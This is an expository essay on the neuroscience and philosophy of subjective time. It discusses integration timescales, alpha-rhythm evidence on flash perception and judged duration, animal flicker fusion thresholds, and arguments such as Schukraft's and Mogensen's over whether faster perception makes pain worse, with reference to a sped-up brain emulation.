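Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, describe three kinds of integration that they think experience needs. Over about 100 to 300 milliseconds, the brain combines inputs into a single content, such as a word. Over longer periods, it connects these contents. Someone who hears "The mouse in my office is broken" pictures a computer mouse, but if the last word is "dead" she pictures an animal, so the end of the sentence affects how she experiences the beginning. Over more than about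 three seconds, the brain places these contents in a stream of consciousness.

Northoff and Zilio's explanation starts with the brain's activity before a stimulus arrives. When a person hears a sound, that earlier activity interacts with the brain's reaction to the sound instead of simply adding to a fixed reaction. Slow activity from before the sound continues through the response and connects the new content to what came earlier. They call this temporo-spatial expansion. It would explain how a sound could fit into a continuing experience, but a brain could combine old activity with new input without being conscious, so showing that these interactions occur supports only part of the theory.

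Northoff and Zilio aren't firm about the durations. They put the upper limit of the second kind of integration at three seconds in one passage and one second in another, and they cite estimates that a person's sense of the present can extend to 30 or even 100 seconds. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested which timescales produce the stream of consciousness.

### If every timescale shrinks together

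If the whole system runs 1,000 times faster, an assembly that lasted one second now lasts one millisecond, and a neural timescale of 131 milliseconds becomes 0.131 milliseconds. Every autocorrelation curve keeps its shape while its time axis shrinks, so the ratios between timescales stay the same.

The overall pattern that Northoff and Zilio emphasise would also survive a uniform speed-up. They draw on evidence that brain activity is roughly scale-free, meaning that its power at frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*^β over a wide range. Speeding everything up raises every frequency by the same factor, which leaves the exponent β unchanged. After a thousandfold speed-up, recordings that covered 0.01 to 100 cycles per second would have to cover 10 to 100,000.

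A theory based on ratios therefore predicts that a brain sped up a thousandfold has the same experience in a thousandth of the clock time. If a theory instead requires an assembly to last about one second by the clock, it predicts that the sped-up brain has no lived present, or at least a very different one.

Varela is easier to read as holding the first kind of theory. He used seconds to describe human brains, but he explained the length of the present by interactions between assemblies of neurons. If these interactions happen 1,000 times faster, the present should be 1,000 times shorter by the clock and seem the same to the subject. Vargas, Canales-Johnson and Fuentes (2013), in *Francisco Varela's neurophenomenology of time*, object that his comparison between brain and experience relies on clock time rather than lived time. This is a fair criticism of his attempt to explain experience,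 but measuring assemblies in seconds doesn't commit him to the view that they must last one second.

Northoff's theory also seems to be about ratios, although less clearly. Northoff and Zilio treat the overlap of multiple timescales as fundamental, and nesting is a relationship between fast and slow activity. The frequency bands they name could just be those of the human brain. Someone could instead read the theory as requiring these particular bands, but then it would need a reason why slow activity must be slow by an outside clock and not only relative to the rest of the brain.

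Neither reading fully supports the step count view. Varela thought that cognitive scientists should abandon the computational picture of time as a sequence of separate moments, and he defined a mind partly by its continuous exchange with its surroundings. In *The past, present and future of time-consciousness*, Shaun Gallagher argues for making this exchange even more central. Northoff's theory is about the activity of brains, while the woman in the simulated house has only numbers that represent such activity. A computational functionalist would answer that the numbers change in the same nested pattern, and that changing the clock rate preserves this pattern. If Northoff's theory requires the pattern to exist in the hardware's own physical activity, the woman might not be conscious at any speed.

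A mind-only speed-up is harder to reconcile with either theory. Suppose the woman, running at 1,000 times normal speed, listens to someone in the ordinary world say that the mouse is broken. If her brain can connect contents over three seconds of her own time, it can connect only three milliseconds of the speech, much less than a syllable. She could record the sentence and replay it faster, but she couldn't hear it directly as a sentence.

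### If only the fast timescales shrink

Engineers may be unable to make elementary events in a brain ten times faster without also speeding up slower processes. If an assembly forms after 20 rounds of signalling and each round takes 50 milliseconds, it takes a second to form. If engineers cut each round to 5 milliseconds, it forms in a tenth of a second. To keep it at one second, they would have to change how the neurons interact so that the assembly needs 200 rounds.

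That brain would go through different states from the original, so even the step count view wouldn't predict the same experience in less time. On Varela's theory, each present would still last a second but would contain ten times as many elementary events. On Northoff's, a one-second period of integration that used to hold five contents of 200 milliseconds each would now have to hold 50. The person's experience might be much more detailed if the brain could still integrate them, but if it couldn't, the contents might no longer form a coherent stream.

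It is unclear how much longer, if at all, a minute would then feel. Counting contents suggests ten times as long, but counting felt presents suggests no change. Someone who holds the step count view can't settle this from the computation alone, because both counts describe the same run of the same program.

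## Do brain rhythms set the rate at which we perceive?

Some neuroscientists think that the contents of visual experience arrive at a regular rate, which would make them easier to count, and that the brain's alpha rhythm sets this rate. The alpha rhythm is a rise and fall in electrical activity, about 8 to 12 times a second, which EEG electrodes pick up most strongly over the visual areas at the back of the head. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the brain combines all the visual input that arrives during one alpha cycle into a single percept, much as a film camera records on a single frame everything that happens while its shutter is open.

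### Two flashes in one cycle

Suppose that each cycle lasts a time *T* and that two very brief flashes arrive a time *d* apart, where *d* is shorter than *T*. If the first flash is equally likely to arrive at any point in a cycle, the probability that both fall in the same cycle is

1 − *d*/*T*.

At 10 cycles per second, each cycle (*T*) lasts 100 milliseconds. Two flashes 40 milliseconds apart fall in the same cycle only if the first arrives in the cycle's first 60 milliseconds, which happens 60 percent of the time. At 12 cycles per second, a cycle lasts about 83 milliseconds and the chance falls to 52 percent. People with faster alpha rhythms should therefore see two separate flashes more often.

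The hypothesis also predicts that two flashes separated by a fixed interval will look simultaneous when they fall within one frame and successive when they fall in different frames, as *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* explains. Francisco Varela and colleagues tested this in 1981. According to *Attention and working memory*, people judged such flashes to be simultaneous when they came at one phase of the alpha cycle and successive when they came at the opposite phase.

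The simplest version can't be quite right, though. *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, by Samaha and Romei, describes a 1977 experiment by Coffin and Ganz in which people almost always saw a single flash when the gap between two flashes was 12 milliseconds. At 10 cycles per second, at least 12 percent of those pairs should have fallen in different cycles and been seen as two. The visual system's response to a flash may outlast the flash, so that two responses can merge even when the flashes fall in different cycles. In that case, temporal resolution depends on more than the alpha rhythm.

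### Do people with faster rhythms see more flashes?

Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, found that people with faster alpha rhythms could tell two flashes from one at shorter gaps. They analysed results from 20 people, after excluding three who performed near chance. On half of the trials, participants saw two 40-millisecond flashes separated by 10 to 50 milliseconds. On the other half, they saw one flash that lasted as long as one of these pairs, including the gap, so they could not use total duration to tell one flash from two. The correlation between alpha frequency and the gap a person needed was −0.50 when the researchers measured alpha with participants' eyes closed, and −0.61 when they measured it just before the flashes.

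Alpha was also faster before a person's correct answers than before their mistakes, but only by a few hundredths of a cycle per second. Samaha and Postle suggest that EEG may understate the change because it averages over groups of neurons that don't all change speed. They also point out that someone who reports one flash may have missed the other instead of fusing the two. This could happen if the flashes arrived at opposite phases of the alpha cycle, one when the visual system was more responsive and the other when it was less. Showing people two flashes with different patterns could distinguish these explanations, since fusion should make them see a combination of both patterns.

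Other researchers have tried to change the rhythm directly. Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, used an illusion in which people who see one flash and hear two beeps close together often report a second flash. They varied the time between the beeps from 36 to 204 milliseconds and found that the illusion usually faded at about 100 milliseconds. Among the 22 participants, those with longer alpha cycles tended to experience the illusion at longer gaps (a correlation of 0.70).

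In a second experiment, they passed a weak alternating current through the back of the head in 12 people. When the current matched a person's own alpha frequency, the limit averaged 97.9 milliseconds. The limit rose to 106.4 milliseconds with a current 2 cycles per second slower and fell to 92.7 milliseconds with one 2 cycles per second faster.

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, because the researchers chose the frequency. But the changes were only about a third as large as the simplest hypothesis predicts. Slowing a rhythm from 10 cycles per second to 8 makes each cycle 25 milliseconds longer, and speeding it up to 12 makes each about 17 milliseconds shorter. Either the current only partly changed the rhythm or the illusion also depends on something else.

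Later attempts to change the rhythm have had mixed results. *Temporal binding window and sense of agency are related processes* reports that electrical current at 14 cycles per second narrowed the interval over which people combined events, compared with current at 8. The researchers didn't stimulate any other part of the head for comparison, so they couldn't be sure that the effect came from the visual areas. Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018), in *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, used rhythmic lights and sounds instead of current. Participants' accuracy then rose and fell over time, and did so faster after a faster rhythm. But in one experiment in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception*, a faster rhythm made people no better at separating two flashes and, if anything, slightly worse.

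### Does a faster rhythm make time seem longer?

An older idea is that the brain estimates durations by counting the ticks of an internal clock, and that the alpha rhythm sets the clock's speed. *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception* (Mioni, Shelp and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 18 people. Participants first watched a grey circle appear for 600 milliseconds to learn that duration. Then they judged whether circles shown for 300 to 900 milliseconds matched it, while receiving alternating current at their own alpha frequency or at 2 cycles per second above or below that frequency.

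With faster current, people judged a given circle to last longer, as circles shown more briefly seemed to match the standard. Only the difference between the fastest and slowest currents was statistically significant, and people's judgements became no more precise. Mioni and colleagues had no EEG recordings from after the stimulation, so they couldn't confirm that it had changed the alpha rhythm.

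Even if alpha does drive an internal clock, the result depends on the clock running at different speeds during learning and testing. A clock that ticks 10 times a second ticks six times during the 600-millisecond standard. If it then speeds up to 12 ticks a second, it reaches six in 500 milliseconds, so a 500-millisecond circle matches the remembered standard. If the clock had also run at 12 ticks a second during learning, the standard would have been about seven ticks, and a 600-millisecond circle would have matched it. The researchers therefore taught people the standard before turning on the current. They showed it again as a reminder during the test, but argued that so few reminders wouldn't replace the original memory.

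Changing the clock rate creates no such mismatch for the woman in the simulated house, so the experiment gives no reason to expect her to judge that her breakfast lasted longer than an hour.

More recent studies disagree about how alpha relates to judged duration. In *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested 55 people with durations from about a tenth of a second to just over a second. They concluded that alpha frequency predicts how sensitively someone judges durations. The current in Mioni's experiment, by contrast, shifted judgements without making them more precise. *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness* found no relationship between peak alpha frequency and time perception in any of three experiments, although these tests were exploratory.

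*Spontaneous Oscillatory Activity in Episodic Timing* examined how much time the brain spent in bursts of alpha activity, rather than the rhythm's speed. Participants estimated how long a four-minute rest had lasted. Among 26 people who rested before a long timing task, those who spent more time in alpha bursts gave longer estimates. The researchers found no such relationship among 45 people who rested after the task.

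### The dispute over replication

Buergers and Noppeney (2022) posed the main challenge to the flash experiments in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*. They tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two. They measured each person's ability to tell one flash from two separately from the person's general tendency to answer "two". They found that alpha frequency affected neither, whether they compared different people or different moments in the same person.

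Samaha and Romei, who had each coauthored one of the positive studies, responded with a meta-analysis of 27 experiments. They estimated the correlation between alpha frequency and temporal resolution at 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.39 to 0.53. The average correlation was in the predicted direction in every experiment, including Buergers and Noppeney's. When they counted all 75 reported correlations separately, 27 of them from Buergers and Noppeney, the estimate fell to 0.31 but remained well above zero. They found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but calculated that only 112 or more unpublished experiments averaging no effect would make the correlation small.

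Samaha and Romei also suggest why Buergers and Noppeney might have missed the effect. The flashes appeared 15 degrees to the left of where participants were looking, close to the blind spot of one eye, so some people may have seen them with only the other. The single flashes were also shorter than the pairs, and after days of practice participants might have learned to tell them apart by total duration. These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they explain the result. Samaha and Romei acknowledge that Buergers and Noppeney ran enough trials to be well placed to detect changes within a person.

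A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about 21 percent of the variation between people. It also doesn't establish that alpha sets temporal resolution. People with faster alpha rhythms tend to do better on a range of cognitive tasks, so alpha speed and temporal resolution could both reflect how well a person's brain works in general. For example, in three studies that included people with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, people with slower alpha rhythms also had a lower critical flicker fusion frequency, above which a flashing light looks steady. But the disease might slow the rhythm and impair vision separately.

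Studies published since then haven't settled which kinds of perception are linked to alpha frequency. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) found no link for illusions in which motion changes an object's apparent position, though it describes the earlier evidence from flashes as solid. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) concludes that alpha affects how people combine signals about their own bodies over time. Critics want a clearer hypothesis as well as more data. *The Influence of Alpha Frequency on Temporal Binding across the Senses* (2024) argues that its defenders should specify which kinds of perception it applies to, and *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* finds that researchers have analysed their data in very different ways.

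The correlation between alpha frequency and the ability to tell two flashes apart is probably real. The evidence that changing the rhythm changes this ability is weaker, because it comes from small studies with inconsistent results. Even a causal effect wouldn't show that alpha divides experience into frames.

### Does experience come in snapshots?

The wagon-wheel illusion once looked like direct evidence that brain rhythms set the rate at which we perceive. If a filmed wheel turns three quarters of the distance between two spokes from one frame to the next, it seems to turn backwards by a quarter. Dale Purves and colleagues reported in 1996 that people sometimes see this reversal when watching a real moving pattern in continuous light. Rufin VanRullen and colleagues later found that reversals were most common when the pattern repeated about ten times a second, which is consistent with the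 brain taking about 13 snapshots a second.

Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman tested this explanation in 2004 by showing people two moving patterns at once. If the brain took snapshots of the whole scene, both patterns should have appeared to reverse together, but they usually reversed at different times. They proposed that neurons responding to opposite directions of motion compete, and that people see a reversal when the neurons for the wrong direction occasionally win. The brain could still take separate snapshots of each object, but then a person's visual experience would have no single frame rate.

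Other findings count against a single rate. Touch may depend on the faster beta rhythm, while Ronconi, Baldauf and Melcher (2023) describe evidence that the slower theta rhythm matters when people combine events across both space and time. Samaha and Romei, in an overview of later work, report that surrounding the flashes with a high-contrast ring greatly improves people's ability to separate them. The ring also seems to weaken the link with alpha. If a ring can do this, the alpha rhythm doesn't impose a fixed limit on how finely people see in time.

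White (2018) reviewed the wider evidence in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* and found no consistent support for any proposed frame length. He notes that a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity need not produce a rhythm in experience. A theory of frames also has to explain what starts a new frame, where information is held until then, and how one frame connects with the next. *In The Interest Of Saving Time* (2018) argues that the data used to support discrete perception also fit continuous perception.

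Michael Herzog, a vision scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, thinks that perception is discrete but much slower than alpha. In a 2019 experiment, he, Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines farther and farther out, which looked like two streams moving apart. If the lower half of one line in a stream was shifted slightly to one side, people saw the other lines in that stream as shifted too. If a later line had the opposite shift, the two shifts tended to cancel out, and people couldn't report them separately even when they tried.

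Shifts could combine in this way over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the person, provided they fell in the same window of time. Even two shifts that were close together didn't combine if a window ended between them. The first window started when the lines appeared, so its timing didn't depend on the phase of a rhythm that was already running.

Herzog argues that someone with windows this long can still tell apart flashes only 50 milliseconds apart because the brain processes its input unconsciously and in fine detail before producing a conscious percept. Neuroscience News' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?* reports that his model combines continuous processing with discrete moments of consciousness. On this account, the percept can include the duration and order of events, just as it includes their colours. We could then infer little about how long an experience feels from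 the number of updates. Anyone who does measure felt duration by counting updates would also have to choose between about ten alpha cycles a second and about two of Herzog's windows.

Evidence that percepts change in jumps also isn't evidence that consciousness has gaps. A film projector goes dark between frames, but a computer screen can keep showing one picture until the next replaces it. If the brain holds each percept in the same way, the person is conscious throughout, although what she sees changes in steps. Different features might also update at different times. Introspection can't rule out gaps, because nobody would experience a gap, just as the emulated woman wouldn't notice a pause in her program.

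### From 10 cycles a second to 10,000

The stimulation experiments suggest that a slightly faster alpha rhythm can improve temporal resolution and might lengthen judged duration. None of them measured felt duration, because participants only reported how many flashes they saw or compared a circle's duration with that of one they remembered.

The experiments also covered frequencies between roughly 8 and 14 cycles per second. A thousandfold increase would take a rhythm of 10 cycles per second to 10,000, so each cycle would last a tenth of a millisecond. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, so ordinary neurons couldn't fire that fast. The limit may be much lower. The current in Mioni's experiment had less effect on people whose alpha rhythms were already fast, so the researchers suggested that the visual system can't use a clock signal beyond a certain speed.

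Speeding up the neurons as well would avoid this problem, but it would differ from the experiments, in which the flashes and most of the body's processes kept their usual pace. Speeding up the whole system would shrink *d* and *T* by the same factor, so flashes that shared a cycle 60 percent of the time would still do so. The same would be true in the simulated house if the clock rate changed. The alpha hypothesis doesn't require a cycle to last about a tenth of a second by an outside clock.

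Speeding up the mind alone would shrink only *T*. With a fast enough camera, the woman would easily see two flashes, because the 40-millisecond gap between them would last 400 of her alpha cycles.

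## Do animals with faster vision live through more time?

Some animals can see a light flicker at frequencies too high for humans to notice. If their brains also run faster than ours, each second might feel longer to them. They would then be natural examples of a mild mind-only speed-up, since the world around them keeps its ordinary pace.

### Measuring flicker fusion

To find an animal's critical flicker fusion frequency, researchers flash a light faster and faster until the animal stops seeing it flicker. One way to tell when that happens is to train the animal. In one experiment, researchers gave chickens a choice between a flickering window and a steady one, rewarded correct choices with food, and raised the frequency until the chickens could no longer tell the windows apart.

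The other method is the electroretinogram, a recording of the retina's electrical response to light. Researchers raise the flash rate until the response stops following the flashes. This method is more common. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* lists 93 measurements from 81 species, 74 of them from retinal recordings.

A retina may respond to each flash even though later stages of the visual system blur the flashes together, so behavioural tests often give lower thresholds. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared 34 vertebrate species and detected no overall difference between the two methods. But their estimate was imprecise enough to miss a difference of about 10 Hz (cycles per second). Here are some of the values they collected:

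| Animal | Threshold (Hz) | Method | Light in which it is usually active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | Retinal recording | Bright |
| Tokay gecko | 20 | Retinal recording | Dim |
| Cat | 55 | Retinal recording | Dim |
| Human | 60 | Behaviour | Bright |
| Dog | 80 | Behaviour | Bright |
| Chicken | 87 | Behaviour | Bright |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 | Behaviour | Bright |
| Starling | 100 | Retinal recording | Bright |
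| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | Retinal recording | Bright |

The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, reaches 146 Hz, and Mogensen gives 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The extremes are less certain. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* gives values from 0.57 Hz for a snail to 300–500 Hz for a fire beetle. But the beetle's figure came from its heat-sensing pit organ, not its eyes, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it wasn't accurate.

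The human figure of 60 Hz is a rough guide too. *Assessing Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* gives 35 to 40 Hz as typical for adults, while *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* gives 50 to 90 Hz. The result depends on the light's brightness, colour and size, and on where it falls on the retina. Some researchers have found that people can detect flicker at 500 Hz, apparently because of rapid eye movements along the edges of an image. Healthy people differ by up to about 30 Hz, according to *The speed of sight*.

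### Why some animals see faster

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have the highest thresholds, because processing visual information quickly takes energy and a large animal that can't turn quickly has less use for fast vision. As predicted, thresholds rose by about 13 Hz with a tenfold increase in resting metabolic rate per gram of body mass, and fell by about 2 Hz with an extra 10 kilograms of body mass.

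Light level made a bigger difference. Species active in dim light had thresholds about 41 Hz lower than those active in bright light. A starling's threshold, for example, is 45 Hz higher than a cat's. The statistical model predicts a gap of about 48 Hz, with 41 due to light, 6 to metabolism and less than 1 to size.

A larger study in 2026 found similar patterns in 237 species, including insects. The results support Autrum's hypothesis that animals evolve senses suited to their way of life, as University of Galway's *Fast paced lives demand faster vision* explains. Flying species had thresholds about twice those of non-flying species, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others*, and animals that chase moving prey had higher thresholds than those that eat slow or stationary food.

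These findings explain why fast vision is useful to a flycatcher, but it takes several more steps to conclude that the flycatcher's seconds feel longer.

### From flicker to longer seconds

Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, set out the case for thinking that species differ in how much time they experience. He was working for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies, among other things, how to compare the welfare of different species. He examined the evidence from flicker separately in *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020). Together, the two essays suggest an argument with these steps:

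- An animal with a higher flicker threshold takes in visual information at a finer temporal grain.
- Its brain as a whole works faster to keep up with its eyes.
- Some of this faster processing is conscious.
- Faster conscious processing makes each second feel longer.
- A pain that feels longer is worse, even if it lasts just as long by the clock.

Schukraft estimated about a 70 percent chance that species differ in their experience of time enough to matter morally. He counted a difference as large enough if some animals spend at least half their waking lives experiencing time at least twice as fast as some others. He based this estimate on flicker, reaction times, birdsong and human reports. He thought that songbirds and honeybees probably have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

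The argument can fail at the retina, because a recording from the eye doesn't show what the brain does with the signal. In Trinity College Dublin's *Time is in the eye of the beholder*, Graeme Ruxton, who worked on the 2013 study, argues that fast eyes would be no use to an animal whose brain couldn't process their signals equally quickly. This is a good reason to expect some part of the brain to keep up, but that part might only control reflexes.

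Changes in light cause more problems for using flicker thresholds to measure how fast animals experience time. When someone enters a dim room, her threshold falls and she finds it harder to follow a fly's path, but the fly doesn't seem to speed up and its buzz doesn't rise in pitch. Schukraft concludes that an animal's current threshold doesn't determine how fast it experiences time, and he uses each animal's maximum threshold instead. This solves the problem for one animal in changing light, but not for comparisons between species. A cat's maximum may be low because its eyes suit the dark, where collecting light for longer makes faint objects easier to see. If we ignore the part of the gap between starlings' and cats' thresholds that light explains in the model, there is little evidence left that starlings experience time faster.

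Vision might also be faster or slower than an animal's other senses. Humans need about the same minimum gap between two stimuli to tell which came first, whether they see, hear or feel them. Songbirds have excellent temporal resolution in both sight and hearing. But Schukraft knew of no systematic comparison across senses and species. Bats navigate largely by sound and rats rely heavily on their whiskers, so their flicker thresholds are weak evidence of how fast their minds work.

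Birdsong shows how hard it is to infer longer experience from finer temporal resolution, even within one sense. Zebra finches' contact calls repeat a pattern every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, less than most estimates of the shortest interval that human hearing can resolve. Some ornithologists have suggested that birds' hearing in effect stretches time. Schukraft compares the finches to native speakers of a language, who can follow rapid speech that a learner can't. The native speakers are better at processing those sounds, but nobody thinks they experience time more slowly.

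Much of the fastest processing may not be conscious. An assassin fly needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain. But people pull their hands away from a hot stove before they feel pain, and flies seem to pursue their targets by following simple, built-in rules. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has more to work out, such as whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. Its threshold of 120 Hz is therefore better evidence of fast conscious thought than the tsetse fly's 145 Hz.

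Schukraft ended up at about 40 percent for the claim that flicker thresholds roughly track the speed of experience under ideal conditions, meaning in animals that live in bright places, depend on vision and behave flexibly. He thought there was a 45 percent chance that humans ever have real changes in how fast they experience time. If they do, he put the chance that species differ at 90 percent, and if they don't, at 55 percent. Combining these gives

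0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71,

which is his overall estimate that species differ. If they do, he put the chance that flicker thresholds track the difference under ideal conditions at 55 percent, and 0.71 × 0.55 is about 0.39. These are one person's judgements, but they show how much of his 70 percent didn't depend on flicker.

### A 31-metre fall

Researchers can test the link between temporal resolution and felt duration in humans, who can report when time seems to slow down. Stetson and colleagues did this with a free-fall experiment. They first measured the fastest rate at which people could still read digits on an alternating display of lights. Then they dropped 20 people 31 metres at an amusement park and asked them to read the display on the way down. If fear increases the brain's temporal resolution, the participants should have been able to read digits that normally alternated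 too fast for them.

They couldn't, but they estimated that their own falls had lasted 36 percent longer, on average, than other people's. Stetson and colleagues suggested that fear leads people to store richer memories, which makes the event seem longer when they look back on it. On this explanation, the fall changed how long people later judged it to have lasted without changing how long it felt as it happened.

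A fall of 31 metres takes only about two and a half seconds, and the participants knew they were safe. Schukraft notes that time might slow down only for people who think they are about to die, and that a study of 20 people could miss a modest improvement. He also describes an experiment by Hagura and colleagues with a different result. When people were about to reach for something, images seemed to last longer, flicker seemed slower, and they identified more of the letters that flashed past. The effect occurred only just before a movement, but it suggests that resolution and apparent duration sometimes change together.

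Something can seem to last longer without the rest of experience slowing down. If one picture in a repeating series is different from the rest, people think it stays on the screen for longer. But when researchers presented a flicker or a sound with the odd picture, the flicker didn't seem slower and the sound didn't seem lower in pitch.

### Counting frames

We can't tell from experiments like these whether a flycatcher's seconds feel longer unless we know what felt duration is. A flycatcher presumably doesn't find its own life slow, because it has nothing to compare it with. Mogensen suggests looking for whatever changes when time seems to slow down for a person, and then asking whether its usual level differs between species. He considers two candidates.

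The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme thinks that consciousness comes in separate units, which she calls quanta, and that how long an experience feels depends on how many quanta it contains. On her theory, whatever a quantum presents seems to take one subjective unit of time, so an event spread over 20 quanta feels twice as long as one spread over 10. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed a similar idea in the 19th century.

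Most people don't notice any frames, but Merino-Rajme says we form a rough impression of how many have gone by. Mogensen thinks Merino-Rajme's theory could work without this claim. The number of frames could determine how long an experience feels even if nobody keeps count. A person whose frames had sped up might notice the change only because she could see new details, such as an assassin fly correcting its course in mid-air.

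If frame rate is proportional to flicker threshold, a pied flycatcher (146 Hz) has about 2.4 frames for each human frame (60 Hz), so a minute of pain would feel to the bird like almost two and a half minutes. But the ratio falls to 1.6 if the human threshold is 90 Hz, and rises to almost 3.7 if it is 40 Hz. Flicker thresholds also may not be frame rates, and the frames that Herzog proposes are far too long to match them.

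### The speed of thought

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain felt duration by comparing the speed of thought with the speed of events. If time itself slowed down, our minds would slow down with it and we wouldn't notice. So when time seems to slow, it makes sense to look for a mismatch between the speed of a person's thoughts and the speed of events around her. Phillips thinks we are directly aware of how much we think between the start and end of an event. Arstila thinks we notice the mismatch indirectly, for example because we can shift our attention or react more often than usual before the event ends.

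Both apply this to emergencies. In one study, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took only a few seconds. Most of the people interviewed said their thoughts had sped up. But five minutes is about 100 times as long as three seconds, and thoughts are unlikely to speed up that much, so some of the effect probably comes from memory or exaggeration.

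This theory is about thought, so it doesn't predict that fear speeds up vision. That makes it a better fit for the free-fall result than frame counting is. But it makes flicker thresholds much less useful as evidence, because an animal could have very fast vision without thinking any faster.

Comparing species also requires a way to measure how much an animal thinks. Human thoughts may be similar enough that we can say one person had more of them during a skid than another. Mogensen doubts that we can compare very different minds this way, and likens it to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

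Both theories imply that the 3.6-second breakfast feels an hour long to the woman in the simulated house, provided her emulation is conscious. The clock-rate change speeds up her thoughts, her breakfast and any frames her program produces by the same factor of 1,000. If she watches a real coffee mug fall, the speed-of-thought theory implies that the fall feels extremely long, because she has 1,000 times as many thoughts while it happens. Frame counting implies the same if her visual frames speed up too.

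### Why would a longer feeling be worse?

Schukraft defends the last step of his argument by comparing duration with intensity. If two animals get the same electric shock and it hurts one more, we care about how much it hurts, not the voltage. He thinks we should treat duration the same way and care about how long the pain feels. But the comparison shows only that we should care about how long the pain lasts, not how long the shock lasts, and we can measure how long the pain lasts with a clock.

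Mogensen thinks both theories of felt duration may be correct, but that neither gives us a reason to think a pain is worse because it feels longer. On the speed-of-thought theory, a pain feels longer because the person's other thoughts move faster relative to events around her. He finds it hard to see why that alone would make the pain worse. Racing thoughts could lead someone to dwell on her pain and feel it more intensely, but then the pain's intensity has changed as well as its felt duration.

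Mogensen argues that frames can't be the basic unit for measuring pain, even though more frames of pain sounds like more pain. He considers a mind whose experience is continuous. If it has one long frame for as long as it stays conscious, then eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Saying that it has no frames, or infinitely many, gives equally strange results. So anyone who thinks that more frames make a pain worse has to explain why.

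He offers two explanations. One is that finer resolution lets an animal feel peaks of pain that would otherwise blur into an average. Suppose that a pain alternates rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and that its badness is the square of its intensity. An animal that feels every change has an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. An animal whose frames average the two intensities feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. This explanation assumes that intense pain is disproportionately bad and that slower frames average intensities. It gives no reason to think that a steady pain is worse at a higher frame rate.

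The other explanation assumes that we are unconscious between frames. Faster frames might then leave less of each second empty.

### Mogensen's limit

Suppose that each conscious percept lasts *x* milliseconds and that an unconscious gap of *y* milliseconds follows it. Experience then fills a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If percepts come *k* times as often but each still lasts *x* milliseconds, the fraction rises to *kx*/(*x* + *y*), so a minute of pain contains *k* times as much pain as before. This can continue only until the gaps disappear and the fraction reaches 1. At that point

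*k* = (*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If percepts and gaps both last 50 milliseconds, there are 10 percepts in a second, and they fill half of it. Doubling the rate to 20 fills the whole second, so faster frames can at most double the amount of pain. The flycatcher's ratio of 2.4 would then be impossible, because about 24 percepts of 50 milliseconds each would take 1.2 seconds. Human gaps would have to be at least 1.4 times as long as human percepts to allow that ratio.

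A thousandfold increase would require humans to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives, with a gap of almost 50 seconds after each 50-millisecond percept. Nobody knows what *x* and *y* are, or whether there are any gaps at all.

Faster frames might not add pain even below the limit, because each percept might get shorter as the rate rises. This would happen in a whole-system speed-up, which shrinks percepts and gaps by the same factor, and in a clock-rate change if the program's steps determine how long percepts and gaps last. Either way, experience would fill the same fraction of each hour as before. If the woman had a headache for an hour by the outside clock, frame counting implies that she would feel 1,000 times as much pain as someone with the same headache at normal speed, while the theory based on gaps implies that she would feel no more. Mogensen points out that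 this theory still measures pain by clock time, leaving out only the time when nobody was feeling it.

### Replies to Mogensen

Michael St. Jules has suggested a way around the limit. If each percept is instantaneous and we add up percepts instead of the time they fill, any number of them can fit into a second and each can count in full. The flycatcher could then have 2.4 times as much pain, and a fast emulation 1,000 times as much. But this works only if percepts take no time at all, and St. Jules would still have to answer Mogensen's objection about continuous minds.

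*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, argues that subjective time should be measured by the speed of thought rather than by counting frames. Suppose someone's frames sped up while the brain processes behind a conversation kept their usual pace. If her experience also sped up, she would seem to have the conversation before it happened. The thesis concludes that extra frames add only detail unless thought speeds up too. A defender of frame counting could reply that each new frame presents a smaller part of the conversation, so she wouldn't experience any of it early. But the defender would then have to explain why the conversation feels longer to a person who has no more thoughts during it.

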